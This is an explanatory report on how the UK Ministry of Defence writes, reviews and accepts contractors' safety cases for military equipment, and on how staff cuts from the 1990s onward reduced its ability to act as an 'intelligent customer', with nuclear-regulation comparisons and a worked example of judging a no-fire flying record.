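# The loss of engineering expertise in the UK Ministry of Defence and its ability to judge contractors' safety claims

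## Who writes, checks and accepts a safety case for British military equipment?

The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) runs the British armed forces and buys their aircraft, ships, vehicles and weapons. Private companies design and build most of this equipment, and they often write much of the safety case, the argument that it is safe to use. An MoD official then decides whether to accept that argument. This arrangement depends on the MoD being an "intelligent customer", a buyer with enough competence of its own to understand and challenge what a supplier delivers. From the 1990s onward, job cuts, reorganisation and outsourcing reduced the MoD's engineering expertise. The loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 prompted an independent review of the accident's wider causes, including a deficient safety case.

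### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The Ministry of Defence's current procedure, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the case from the safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, including test results, hazard analyses, incident reports and minutes of meetings. It may be stored in several places, and the MoD may not hold all of it. The report summarises the case at one point in a project, such as the start of trials or entry into service. Because a body of evidence cannot be signed, reviewers read the report and officials sign it.

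A safety case takes the form of an argument because of how British safety law developed. Until 1974, regulations mostly prescribed particular precautions for particular industries, and lawmakers added to them after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year instead set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. After an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations that required safety cases offshore. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* recounts this history. The authority, which regulates military flying from within the MoD, deliberately supplies no template for a safety case, because people could fill one in with little thought. Since a safety case is an argument rather than a list of prescribed precautions to tick off, only someone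 who understands the subject can find its flaws.

In plain terms, according to the Military Aviation Authority, a safety case answers five questions:

- What is the system, and where and how will people use it?
- What could go wrong?
- How bad could it be?
- What has anyone done about it, and what more could they do?
- What happens if it goes wrong anyway?

For each hazard, or thing that could go wrong, the author has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when reducing it further would take far more money, time or effort than the extra safety is worth. Applying this test requires engineering knowledge as well as accounting, because whoever applies it has to know what further reductions the design would allow.

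In an example from the authority's manual, the owner of an aircraft's safety case claims that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. This claim rests on two narrower ones, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. Part of the second claim is that the aircrew are competent. The argument for their competence is that they have passed an approved course, they fly often enough to stay in practice, and examiners reassess them periodically. Each of these points needs evidence. To show that crews stay in practice, a squadron would produce flying orders that set a minimum, an annual allocation of flying hours large enough to meet it, records that enough aircraft were fit to fly, and monthly checks of logbooks. The claim would fail if half the fleet were awaiting repair, even if the logbooks were in order.

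In the example, the squadron's flying orders should contain limits and procedures that reduce each hazard. This assumes that somebody has already identified every credible hazard, and the author must justify that assumption elsewhere in the safety case. The author must then show that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For instance, if the hazard is a crew mishandling an emergency, the author has to show that more training would not reduce the risk enough to justify its cost.

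An RAF officer could check almost all of this, because it concerns the RAF's own people and records. But the claim that the aircraft is safe to operate concerns airworthiness, the fitness of an aircraft to fly without undue danger to its crew, its passengers or people on the ground. Checking that claim requires knowing how the designers expected each part to behave and fail. The design organisation, the company responsible for the design of a piece of equipment, holds most of that knowledge.

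### The organisations that buy the equipment

The part of the ministry that deals with these companies has changed its name and structure several times. From 1971 the Procurement Executive bought new equipment. Three logistics commands, one for each armed service, bought stores for equipment already in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Defence Procurement Executive*. In 1999 the Defence Procurement Agency replaced the Procurement Executive, and in 2000 the Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO) took over the support of in-service equipment for all three services.

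In the same period the ministry grouped its staff into Integrated Project Teams, each of which bought or supported one type of equipment. In the current procedures they are mostly called delivery teams. Here "project team" means either, because the job has stayed much the same. The team holds the contract, deals with the design organisation and is responsible for the safety case.

The Defence Procurement Agency and the DLO merged on 2 April 2007 to form Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S). The new body had about 29,000 staff and a budget of about £16 billion, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Select Committee on Defence Tenth Report*.

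The latest change came with the defence reforms of 2025, which divided the ministry into four areas. One of them, the National Armaments Director Group, is responsible for acquiring and supporting equipment. DE&S's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives 1 April 2025 as the date on which DE&S joined the group and 1 April 2026 as the date of full integration. DE&S had 11,777 civilian and military personnel in that year. (The figure does not compare directly with the 29,000 of 2007, since, for one thing, a separate agency now buys submarines.)

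The ministry is keeping DE&S for a further year as an executive agency, a unit with its own accounts and chief executive, although its staff now work under the directors general of the National Armaments Director Group, led by Rupert Pearce. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (July 2026) still lists DE&S as an executive agency, with the group as its sponsor. The group uses the name National Armaments Materiel for a division that was formerly part of DE&S. The safety rules that project teams follow still carry the DE&S name.

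### From the author to the signature

Those rules centre on one official in the project team, who holds a written delegation of responsibility for safety. This delegation holder owns the safety case whatever the contract's terms, but rarely writes it. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, the contractor "will often develop and maintain" the case on the project team's behalf, and the author of a given report may work for the MoD, the company that designs or supports the equipment, or a third party. The contractor should involve the equipment's users, who know things about its daily operation that a design office does not.

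How much the MoD can see of a contractor's work depends a good deal on the contract. The MoD's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* calls for contracts that define where the contractor's safety duties meet the ministry's, and that require the contractor to supply its safety data in a form the ministry can audit. A team that doesn't ask for the data may end up with only the contractor's conclusions.

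A Project Safety Manager runs the day-to-day work and normally keeps the safety case up to date. The manager may work for the MoD or for a service provider. Everyone who produces safety documents should be a suitably qualified and experienced person (SQEP), the MoD and nuclear industry's term for someone competent to hold a given technical post.

The draft report then goes to a Project Safety Committee, which the delegation holder chairs. Its members can include users, maintainers, trainers, specialist advisers, the prime contractor and the ministry's own safety regulator. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* (2024), only five need to attend for the committee to take decisions: the delegation holder, the safety manager, a representative of the customer within the MoD, the design organisation and the author of the report. The design organisation is normally a company,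 the author often works for one, and the safety manager may too. Contractors can therefore fill three of the five required seats unless a team sets a stricter rule. However, the committee only advises the delegation holder, who makes the decision. Since a recommendation arising from the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle programme, the committee has also had to record challenges to the safety argument and its response to them.

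But the same procedure warns that if the committee tries to control the details of the design, the MoD takes over responsibility that belongs to the designer. MoD staff should instead influence the design by setting requirements and sitting on the contractor's own safety committee. Officials are therefore supposed to understand the design well enough to question it.

An independent safety adviser or auditor, a person or firm outside the team that wrote the safety case, can also check it. Training slides from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) define independence as the ability to give an expert opinion without being vulnerable to commercial, project or other pressure, and recommend an auditor from a separate organisation. In practice, the project team usually hires another contractor for this role. The Ministry of Defence's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety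 Auditor Services* (2016) covers how to choose an auditor, define the work and judge the results. A model contract from the IET suggests fixing the number of site audits, documents and meetings in advance so that the auditor can quote a firm price. This means the customer decides how much scrutiny to pay for before the audit starts. Not every project has an auditor, and the words "if appointed" appear repeatedly in the procedures.

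The Ministry of Defence distinguishes three kinds of approval for a finished report. Committee members "agree" the report, confirming that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. Auditors "endorse" it where the rules for that type of equipment require them to, confirming that it meets policy and good practice. The delegation holder "authorises" it, which means accepting responsibility.

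A contractor cannot give this last signature. DE&S (2025) reserves safety delegations for Crown servants. DE&S says it must be able to show that it is the "controlling mind" in its safety activities, and that it could not effectively hold a contractor to account for failing in such a role. The holder must be competent as well as accountable. *Guidance for SD Assignment Holders* (DE&S, 2024) sets the usual standard at the job profile of a professional engineering manager or above.

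The delegation holder should make sure the project has dealt with the advisers' objections before signing. A holder who rejects specialist advice, whether from an auditor or the original manufacturer, must set out the reasons and evidence in writing. If the holder repeatedly discounts a safety concern that advisers keep raising, a more senior safety official must endorse that decision.

### Who bears the risk

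The report also has to satisfy the people who will use the equipment. A Duty Holder is a named person, usually in the front-line command concerned, who answers for the risk to life from a military activity. For land equipment, the Duty Holder and the delegation holder sign the safety case jointly. For aircraft in service, an Operating Duty Holder owns the whole case. A safety case may properly show that equipment is not safe enough, and the Duty Holder then decides whether to use it anyway. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, the decision passes to officers or officials at two-star level (a major-general or equivalent), who must record why they accept it, such as an overriding military need.

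Outside regulators and specialist bodies also review some reports. Some hold what the ministry calls a "red card", the power to stop an activity, while others can only comment. Their involvement does not relieve the project team of its responsibility. When a project seeks approval for its business case, the officials who examine that case see only a short summary of the safety case report, so their scrutiny is less thorough than it appears.

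This procedure leads to a signature by someone who works for the ministry, because the ministry's people fly the aircraft, drive the vehicles and sleep aboard the ships. The MoD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* starts from the legal duty of care that the ministry owes them as their employer. A contractor may lose money or reputation after an accident, but its staff are seldom on board. Yet the contractor knows most about why the equipment should be safe, so by signing, the ministry accepts the contractor's word about a risk that falls mainly on the ministry's own people.

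Checking a safety case becomes harder over time because equipment can outlast many postings, and the official who signs a revised report may never have met the engineers who made the original argument. The Ministry of Defence's procedure lists protection against high staff turnover and weak corporate memory among the benefits of a written safety case. The ministry still expects people to keep challenging the case's evidence and arguments throughout the equipment's life "in an attempt to refute them". Its procedure ranks arguments whose conclusion follows directly from the evidence highest, followed by those that extend beyond the evidence, and then those that rely on expert opinion or customary practice. To use that ranking, a reader has to recognise where the evidence stops and the author's judgement begins.

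No official could repeat all of a contractor's analysis, and the procedures do not require it. The ministry must take some of the work on trust and can hand some to an auditor. The delegation holder and colleagues in the project team must check the rest, and the person who signs must be able to judge some of it without the contractor's help.

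## What must an intelligent customer be able to do?

Rear Admiral J. R. Shiffner and Commander R. W. Mason of the Royal Navy knew of no agreed definition of an "intelligent customer", so they offered their own in *The Intelligent Customer*, a talk given in November 1994 and published in June 1995. They defined it as a person or group able to specify a requirement that serves the organisation's objectives, and then to ensure delivery to an agreed standard, on time and within budget.

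This definition is not specific to weapons or safety. The functions listed with it show why the role is difficult. The customer first specifies precisely what it wants, citing the right standards and allowing for the conditions in which the equipment will work. Mistakes here are expensive because later changes favour the contractor and can multiply the final price. To judge the bids, the customer's staff must understand the technology and the market well enough to decide whether each bid meets the requirement, how risky any new technology is, and what the consequences of the inevitable compromises will be. They then follow development closely and accept the product only if it meets objective criteria.

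Shiffner and Mason also expected the customer to challenge manufacturers' claims, even when nobody else had a reason to. The Navy's gas turbine specialists were extending how long a ship's Tyne engine could run before replacement. This would save £4 million a year in overhauls, at the expense of the company that held the overhaul contract. The Navy also had to satisfy itself that its munitions would be safe in storage, in transport and in action. This was becoming harder as it bought more weapons from abroad, where suppliers' standards might be less rigorous and their documents incomplete.

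Shiffner and Mason wanted the intelligent customer to have a good background in several branches of engineering and guaranteed access to a specialist in the relevant one. They also wanted strong operational experience and an understanding of spares and support, procurement, contracts, finance and some company law. They admitted that this was a lot to ask, and proposed groups that would combine the skills. Two parts of the ministry could share specialists, provided that both could call on them. Shiffner and Mason rejected contracting out the role itself, and blamed a "hands and eyes off" approach to design for the failure of the Type 996 naval radar to meet its requirement.

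One example is the Sea King helicopter, which had a problem with its tail rotor drive shaft. The original manufacturer wanted to realign the shaft to very high tolerances, which would have grounded the whole fleet. Experienced engineers at the Defence Helicopter Support Authority, which looked after the helicopters in service, argued that such a radical solution was unnecessary. They won the argument, and the helicopters kept flying during the remedial work.

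The example shows that in-house engineers could dispute a manufacturer's advice about its own design. It is harder to say whether they were right about the risk, because Shiffner and Mason describe neither the remedial work nor how the shafts behaved afterwards. The engineers also used their knowledge to keep aircraft flying. Shiffner and Mason thought inexperienced advisers far more likely to "take the safe course", which is plausible when the manufacturer recommends caution. But an inexperienced adviser has no obvious reason to be cautious when the manufacturer's report is reassuring, and seems more likely to follow the manufacturer in either case.

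### The nuclear regulator's stricter version

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites and licenses the companies that run them. Jones's *The Intelligent Customer*, a Canadian regulator's paper, credits ONR with coining the term. The 1994 naval talk of the same title suggests otherwise, but ONR has worked the idea out in more detail than the Navy did. Its inspectors use ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to judge whether a licensee can control the work it buys.

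The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines the intelligent customer as an organisation's capability to understand where and when it needs work, specify that work, set suitable standards, supervise it, and then review, evaluate and accept it. The definition no longer includes time and budget, and instead includes a duty to keep a "clear line of sight" to the safety case and to the justification for whatever the licensee buys.

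To meet this duty the licensee must maintain what ONR calls a core safety capability, meaning the knowledge, experience and resources to control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. Its technical, operational and managerial staff must between them understand the safety case and make sure that the plant operates in accordance with it. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure way to keep such people, but doesn't insist on it. Staff seconded from a parent company can count if the licensee has made sure that the parent cannot recall them and leave a gap. So can "embedded contractors", who train and work under the licensee's arrangements and need no more supervision than an employee. The company that designed the plant can never count as part of the core capability, however long it stays involved.

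The licensee demonstrates its capability partly through documents. It records the posts that matter to safety in a nuclear baseline, appoints competent people to them, and plans for the loss of anyone who is its only expert in a subject. It needs a "make or buy" policy to decide which work it can safely contract out. The board must be able to show that it has scrutinised any large reduction in the core capability.

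ONR's inspectors also ask about particular pieces of work. Staff should be able to explain how they wrote the specification and judged the technical quality of the bids, why they chose the contractor, and how they decided that the result was good enough. When contractors prepare a safety case, the licensee must check that they are qualified, that their method is appropriate, and that they have used the right data and assumptions. It must know the limits of the analysis and be able to question it. The licensee's own staff, not the contractor's, should be able to lead in presenting the argument to the regulator, though they need not know enough to carry out the detailed analysis themselves.

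Readers can easily confuse the intelligent customer with the design authority, particularly because the armed forces and the nuclear industry have used "design authority" differently. Shiffner and Mason called the Sea King's manufacturer its Design Authority. In ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority is part of the licensee. It is responsible for the integrity of the plant's design throughout the plant's life, is independent of the people who operate the plant, and has access to the board. It can approve or reject design changes and recommend that operations stop.

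An intelligent customer is needed for any contracted work that could affect safety, including training, maintenance and construction. The design authority deals only with the design and the safety case, but has to know them much more deeply. ONR expects it to know the reasons for the design, the research behind it, and the assumptions the designers made. It should also be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, although ONR accepts that a close contract with the design company will normally provide this ability. Where the licensee relies on that company for detailed knowledge, the design authority has to act as the intelligent customer for the company's work.

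ONR makes an exception for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, where a central body contracted to the MoD acts as design authority for several sites. Most other military equipment is even further from the civil nuclear model, because the design organisation is a company and the project team is its customer. The team has to question the design without a design authority of its own to consult.

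### Dounreay and the reliance on contractors

Much of ONR's concern about contractors goes back to the 1990s, when nuclear operators were cutting staff and buying in more of their technical work. The best-known case is Dounreay, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's (UKAEA) former fast-reactor research centre on the north coast of Scotland. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable there, and part of the site lost power for 16 hours. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor within the Health and Safety Executive, audited the site with Scotland's environmental regulator. The audit's terms of reference, which a minister gave to Parliament, listed "the effects of contractorisation" first (Hansard, 1998), so the regulators had the issue in mind before they began.

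Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, concluded that the UKAEA was "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions, according to The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*. His team found that four years of reorganisation had weakened the site's management and technical base and left it poorly placed to carry out its main task, decommissioning. The UKAEA had apparently anticipated some of these problems. The Independent had earlier reported that, shortly before an inspection, the UKAEA announced it would move 20 managers from contractors onto its own staff and hire 40 more people.

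The audit criticised the UKAEA's dependence on contractors. Nuclear Engineering International summarised the main conclusions as an increase in contract staff, a loss of experienced workers and a blurring of responsibilities for health and safety. The Irish Times reported in *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* that the inspectors also suspected the UKAEA had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks". This is more serious, because an operator that does not know its risks cannot tell whether a contractor has dealt with them. However, Williams declared the site "currently safe", and the reported conclusions do not include a finding that contractors had done their work badly.

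Official language became a little more careful after the audit. In August, a month before the audit appeared, the Health and Safety Executive had stated in *The United Kingdom's National Report* (1998) that the use of contractors had so far caused no major difficulties with compliance, though it warned that contracting out could move knowledge and experience from the licensee to a third party. In the next edition (2001), the sentence about difficulties covered only "nuclear power stations", which leaves out Dounreay, whose reactors had closed.

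In 1999 the inspectorate audited British Energy, the privatised company that ran eight of the country's nuclear power stations and was cutting jobs. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, later filed the audit report with the US regulator. The inspectors explained in an appendix how to recognise an intelligent customer. They suggested that the simplest question is whether the customer could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and that the next is when it last did any.

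This test is stricter than the one in ONR's current guide, which does not require staff to be able to do the detailed analysis. The inspectors' reason for the stricter test was that specialists who stop practising lose touch with key details. The current test is more realistic for a large organisation, which could hardly employ a practising expert in everything it buys. But it leaves open how well an engineer who has only ever reviewed other people's analysis can judge it.

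### Four abilities

These lists overlap, and most of their items fall under four abilities: specifying the work, understanding the contractor's answer, finding what is missing from it, and refusing to accept it. These abilities require different kinds of knowledge, and an organisation can have some without the others.

To specify the work, the customer needs to know a good deal before the contractor writes anything. If the contract requires only "an assessment of fire risk", the contractor decides which parts of the aircraft to examine, which failures to consider and what data to use. The customer may not learn what the contractor left out, because the contractor will have delivered what the contract required.

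Understanding the contractor's answer means following its method and knowing how far to trust its data and assumptions. A good general engineer can do much of this from the document itself, given time and access to the data. A well-written report helps with this ability more than with the others.

It is hard to tell from a report alone what it has left out. The British Energy auditors wanted a licensee's staff to understand "what is not there and to know what should be there". They also expected staff to compare the safety case's assumptions with the real plant and spot the discrepancies. A reviewer can check every page of a fire assessment, confirm that it deals adequately with each hazard it lists, and still miss a hazard that its author never considered. To notice that hazard, the reviewer must already know the equipment, which usually means having worked on it or on something like it.

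Refusing a safety case requires authority as well as knowledge, and an organisation that can bear the consequences. Inspectors refused one for Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. Its operator, Nuclear Electric, had submitted a safety case for the steel reactor vessels that relied on conservative design, an original pressure test, inspection results, the ability to detect leaks and several other points. Because of the design of the reactor cores, these vessels had received more than twice the neutron radiation of any other steel vessel of the same family, and radiation makes steel brittle. The inspectors rejected the case because the company had extrapolated the properties of the steel from relatively few test results, and they did not accept that its other strengths made up for this. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the company judged that the missing data would cost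 too much to produce, and in July 1993 it announced that the station would close.

A project team that rejects a reassuring safety case has to disappoint its own side as well as the contractor, because the customer loses the use of equipment that it wants and has probably paid for. The inspectors at Trawsfynydd were regulators who did not need the station's electricity, and the consequences of refusal fell on others. The Sea King engineers rejected a manufacturer's advice, but this gave the Navy what it wanted, which was helicopters that could fly.

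### What an audit of procedures can test

Regulators often assess competence indirectly, by checking that an organisation has the right policies, lists of posts, training records and signatures. The inspectorate's dealings with British Energy show how much this can miss. In 1997 and early 1998 inspectors examined the company's procedures for managing its job cuts. They judged the procedures generally acceptable, though they had questions about areas already short of staff. They thought enough people should remain if managers applied the procedures rigorously.

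In March and April 1999 a team went back to look at the results, interviewing more than 250 people at British Energy's two licensed subsidiaries and their main contractors. The subsidiary that ran the English stations had never worked out the minimum set of skills it needed to keep, and in several key areas it depended on a single expert. The Scottish subsidiary kept a register of suitably qualified and experienced people, but for some technical subjects it listed only contractors, and for at least one it listed nobody.

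The auditors also found how this had happened despite procedures that looked sound. Managers were supposed to provide a trained replacement before releasing a member of staff. Some had instead promised to "provide training", with no end date, and let the person go. Others had signed the paperwork after the person had left. Only one manager in the English subsidiary had anything formal in writing about the intelligent customer role.

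The two rounds of inspection are not perfectly comparable because the cuts continued between them. The auditors judged that the problems did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations. But nobody could have found most of these problems by reading the procedures. A series of disappointing products, including poor safety reviews and weak technical advice, prompted the audit.

The records that such an audit examines show little about any of the four abilities. A specification can have every required heading and still omit the most important hazard. A register can show that an engineer has the right degree and ten years' experience, but not that the engineer understood a particular analysis. A reviewer who overlooks an omission leaves no document for an auditor to sample. A file with no rejected safety cases could mean that the contractors are excellent or that the reviewers never refuse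 one.

The inspectorate added Licence Condition 36 to nuclear site licences before the British Energy report came out. The condition now requires licensees to maintain adequate staff and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety, and ONR still inspects against it. At Dounreay, the site inspector, a specialist in leadership and management for safety, and a trainee used a guide on managing organisational change to examine the effect of a reorganisation programme (ONR, 2024). A team like this can judge whether a site is controlling its reorganisation, but to find out whether the site's engineers would catch an error in a stress calculation, ONR would need to send someone who could also catch it.

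Asking staff to explain real pieces of contracted work, as ONR does, is a better test, at least of whether they can specify work and understand the result. The British Energy auditors suggested looking at the work staff routinely do, and noted that professionals can usually recognise others from their own discipline. Giving reviewers a safety case with a deliberate omission would test more directly whether they can find what is missing. An organisation could also ask an outside expert to review a case that its own staff had already accepted, and compare the two sets of comments.

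### An illustrative example: a fleet with no fires

Suppose a contractor claims in a safety case that the risk of a fire on an aircraft is one in ten million per flying hour, and cites as evidence that the fleet has flown 400,000 hours without a fire. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any claim that rests on an absence of accidents.

If fires happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per flying hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 400,000 hours without a fire, the bound is 7.5 fires per million flying hours. The contractor claims 0.1 per million, so the record is compatible with a true rate 75 times as high.

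| True rate of fires, per million flying hours | Fires expected in 400,000 hours | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the contractor's claim) | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 37% |
| 7.5 | 3 | 5% |

Even if fires were ten times as likely as the contractor claims, the fleet would probably not have had one yet. Its flying record is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true. The fleet would need to fly about 30 million hours without a fire for the record alone to support the claim.

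Anyone who knows the formula can find this gap, but it takes an engineer who understands the aircraft to know what could fill it. A competent reviewer would begin by asking where the figure of one in ten million came from, since it cannot have come from 400,000 hours of flying. Often the author has multiplied the chances of several separate events. If the fleet has recorded 40 fuel leaks near hot components, or one every 10,000 hours, and none caught fire, the contractor's figure implies that only one such leak in 1,000 would ignite.

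The 40 leaks can't support that figure either. By the same rule, no fires in 40 leaks gives an upper bound of roughly 3/40, or 7.5%, for the chance that a leak ignites. Multiplying this by the rate of leaks gives 7.5 fires per million hours, as before. The more detailed calculation, though it looks more rigorous, adds nothing without evidence about ignition from outside the fleet's own record. The reviewer might ask for measurements of how hot the components get, and for tests of whether fuel ignites at those temperatures.

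The reviewer would also ask whether a single failure could cause both the leak and the ignition. If a burst pipe could do both, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would underestimate the risk.

The reviewer also has to decide which flying hours count. If a modification created the hazard after the first 300,000 hours, only the last 100,000 are relevant, and the upper bound rises to 30 fires per million hours, or 300 times the claim. Seals and wiring also deteriorate, so hours flown by a young fleet may be poor evidence about an old one. A reviewer would want to see yearly reports of leaks, overheating and damaged wiring, and some check that crews and maintainers report them. Fires on other types of aircraft with the same components would be relevant too. The reviewer should also inspect an aircraft to see whether the pipes and insulation are where the drawings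 show them and whether the fire detectors cover that compartment.

If the contractor cannot supply this evidence, the reviewer should decline to support the figure. The delegation holder must then decide whether to pay for the tests, have the aircraft modified, or ask the Duty Holder to accept a risk that could be 75 times higher than the contractor claims.

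## What did the cuts and reorganisations remove?

Between April 1995 and April 2025, the number of civil servants employed by the MoD fell by 54%, from the equivalent of 121,654 full-time staff to 55,802. These figures come from a written answer to Parliament that covers every year of the period (Ministry of Defence, 2025), reprinted by the UK Defence Journal. The *MOD biannual civilian personnel report* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of 55,351 for April 2026.

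| 1 April | Civil servants (full-time equivalent) | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 121,654 | |
| 1998 | 108,772 | −12,882 |
| 2006 | 88,832 | −19,940 |
| 2010 | 75,651 | −13,181 |
| 2014 | 55,509 | −20,142 |
| 2016 | 51,896 | −3,613 |
| 2024 | 57,875 | +5,979 |
| 2025 | 55,802 | −2,073 |

These figures count all civil servants, whatever their job. The National Audit Office (2019), which audits government spending, lists policy staff, analysts, doctors, engineers and commercial managers among them. Since 1999 the totals have also included the crews of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, which runs the Navy's supply ships. They exclude everyone in uniform, including the RAF officers who held many of the relevant engineering posts. They also do not distinguish between people whose jobs ended and people whose jobs moved to a private company.

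### Engineers and scientists

Separate figures for technical staff are scarce, and the best are old. Hansard (1981) breaks down staff numbers for the Procurement Executive, which then bought the ministry's new equipment. Between 1972 and 1981 the executive shrank by 16%, from 53,963 people to 45,476. Its "professional and technological" staff and its scientists each fell by only about 5%, to 10,816 and 6,604. Industrial workers made up more than half of the lost jobs. The minister warned that reorganisations made the two years hard to compare exactly, but the example shows that a ministry can lose many staff while keeping most of its technical people. A ministry could also lose many technical people with little change in its total staff, so the total alone is not a reliable measure of technical losses.

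By the late 1980s the ministry could not fill all its technical posts. In September 1988 the executive had around 1,100 vacancies for scientists or engineers and around 400 for administrative and clerical staff, out of some 35,000 posts of all kinds (Hansard (1989)). The minister's remedies included special pay additions, national recruitment campaigns and possibly moving offices out of the south-east of England, so the ministry seems to have struggled to attract and keep people rather than decided to do without them.

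Technical people were also well represented at the top. In 1980, 70 of the ministry's 119 civil servants of under-secretary rank and above were qualified scientists or engineers, according to Hansard (1980). The ministry's regular staff statistics can't provide a current figure for comparison because they give only area and grade, not profession.

DE&S advertises engineering as its largest function, with around 3,400 staff. This figure is not directly comparable with the Procurement Executive's 10,816 in 1981. The Procurement Executive included research establishments that DE&S does not have, and DE&S's engineering function includes mathematicians, scientists, and quality and safety specialists.

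The evidence on the reorganisations of the 1990s and 2000s is mostly complaints. In 2004 the general secretary of Prospect, the union for government specialists, said that the number of professionals working for government had fallen by more than a third in ten years (CORDIS, *UK trade union worried about shortage of scientific experts*). That figure covers every department and includes vets and environmentalists as well as engineers. In 2013 the union complained that the MoD had recently stopped asking its staff to record their skills (Prospect, *MOD fails to answer the skills question*). Prospect was defending its members' jobs, so its claims alone can't establish how much expertise the ministry lost. If it was right about the skills records, though, the ministry was making that loss harder for itself to measure.

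The steepest cuts came after 2010, when the government decided to remove 25,000 civilian posts. It did so "without underlying analysis", according to *Challenges in the generation and support of front line forces* (Taylor and Campbell, 2011), which Prospect commissioned from a defence academic and a retired brigadier. Taylor and Campbell also found that the ministry had published strategies in 2005 and 2006 for keeping industrial capabilities and technical skills, but had turned neither into an effective plan for the specialists it needed.

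On a wider count than the one in the table, the civilian workforce fell by 27,670, or 32%, between April 2010 and July 2015. The largest fall came in the years of a voluntary early release scheme (Ministry of Defence, 2015), under which 9,350 people had left by mid-2013 (Ministry of Defence, 2013). Who leaves under a voluntary scheme depends partly on who applies, and engineers with skills that industry wants have good reason to apply.

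A headcount target can also hide what a particular person does. Robert Wood, a test engineer at the ministry's own repair agency, corrected test programs the MoD had bought that failed to find faults in aircraft electronics. He once investigated a computer that made the flaps of Harrier jets oscillate in flight, after the RAF contractor's test equipment had found nothing wrong. He also studied whether the agency could test the Typhoon fighter's electronics itself. The manufacturer supplied no documentation, so he worked out a method by reverse engineering. This was the work of an intelligent customer, and it led to a substantial reduction in the price of the manufacturer's contract. Wood's agency still counted the study as a failure because it had not won the work. This account comes from a campaign leaflet, Prospect's *I'm not a number... I'm a defence engineer* (2011), which gives no sums.

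### The reforms of 1998 and their savings targets

The fullest account of what the ministry removed before 2006 is in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent report by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave on the loss of the Nimrod. Its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* covers the years before the accident. Haddon-Cave drew on internal papers and interviews with many of the officers involved, but he was writing with hindsight, and some of his witnesses had held senior posts in the system they described.

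Haddon-Cave begins with the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, in which a new Labour government reconsidered what the armed forces were for and how the ministry should supply them. The reforms that followed addressed waste. Each of the three services ran its own storage organisation and supply chain, although they increasingly fought together. The ministry had called in the management consultants McKinsey to examine "serious failings" in procurement. It had also put off spending through the 1990s and built up commitments it could not afford. Haddon-Cave accepts that procurement reform was long overdue and that a single supply chain brought considerable financial benefits.

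Even cutting stock needed some technical judgement. The government wanted to reduce the book value of the ministry's stores by 20%, or £2.2 billion, in three years. RAF analysts found that about half of the items in store might be inactive at any one time, but fewer than a tenth were inactive in the long term. Staff disposing of stock had to distinguish the long-term inactive items from the rest, and the ministry appears to have thrown away some spares that it later bought again. Haddon-Cave also questioned whether a central team for "Medical and General Stores" should have been buying specialist aircraft parts, after a seal that did not meet its specification reached the Nimrod fleet.

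The government expected the reforms to pay for themselves quickly. It cut the defence budget by 3% in real terms over three years and assumed that efficiencies would save a further 3% of operating costs in each of four years. General Sir Sam Cowan, the first head of the Defence Logistics Organisation, added his own target in April 2000, when he sent each of its 43,000 people a plan to cut its "output costs", the cost of supporting the front line, by 20% by 2005.

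The ministry took expected savings out of budgets at the start of each year. A part of the organisation expected to save £3 million received £3 million less in April and had to find the savings or run short by the following March. By mid-2002 the DLO had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives under way. Yet it had achieved only 5.6 of the 20 percentage points, with nearly half the time gone.

The ministry brought McKinsey back to find the rest. In September 2002 the consultants reported that the programme had stalled. Their recommendations included cutting the DLO's manpower by 20 to 40% from its April 2002 level, which the ministry accepted. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, told project teams to cut the full cost of owning their equipment by 10% by March 2004 and by another 10% a year later. A plan published in June 2006 would cut staff by 20%, from 27,000 in October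 2004 to 21,600 by March 2008.

Meanwhile the work increased. In its 1998 review, the ministry had planned for two substantial deployments at once, but had not expected both to involve fighting a war, or the two to overlap for longer than six months. British forces entered Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and stayed in both.

The DLO's own safety staff recorded the strain at the time. In the organisation's safety report for 2002, the director responsible described the challenge of "an ever decreasing pool of suitably qualified and experienced personnel". The next year's report stated that airworthiness had not been compromised, but that project teams had lacked the money for some modifications that would have improved it. These reports carry particular weight because they predate the accident. The DLO's business plan for 2003 listed twelve top-level risks, none of which concerned safety.

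### The Chief Engineer and his auditors

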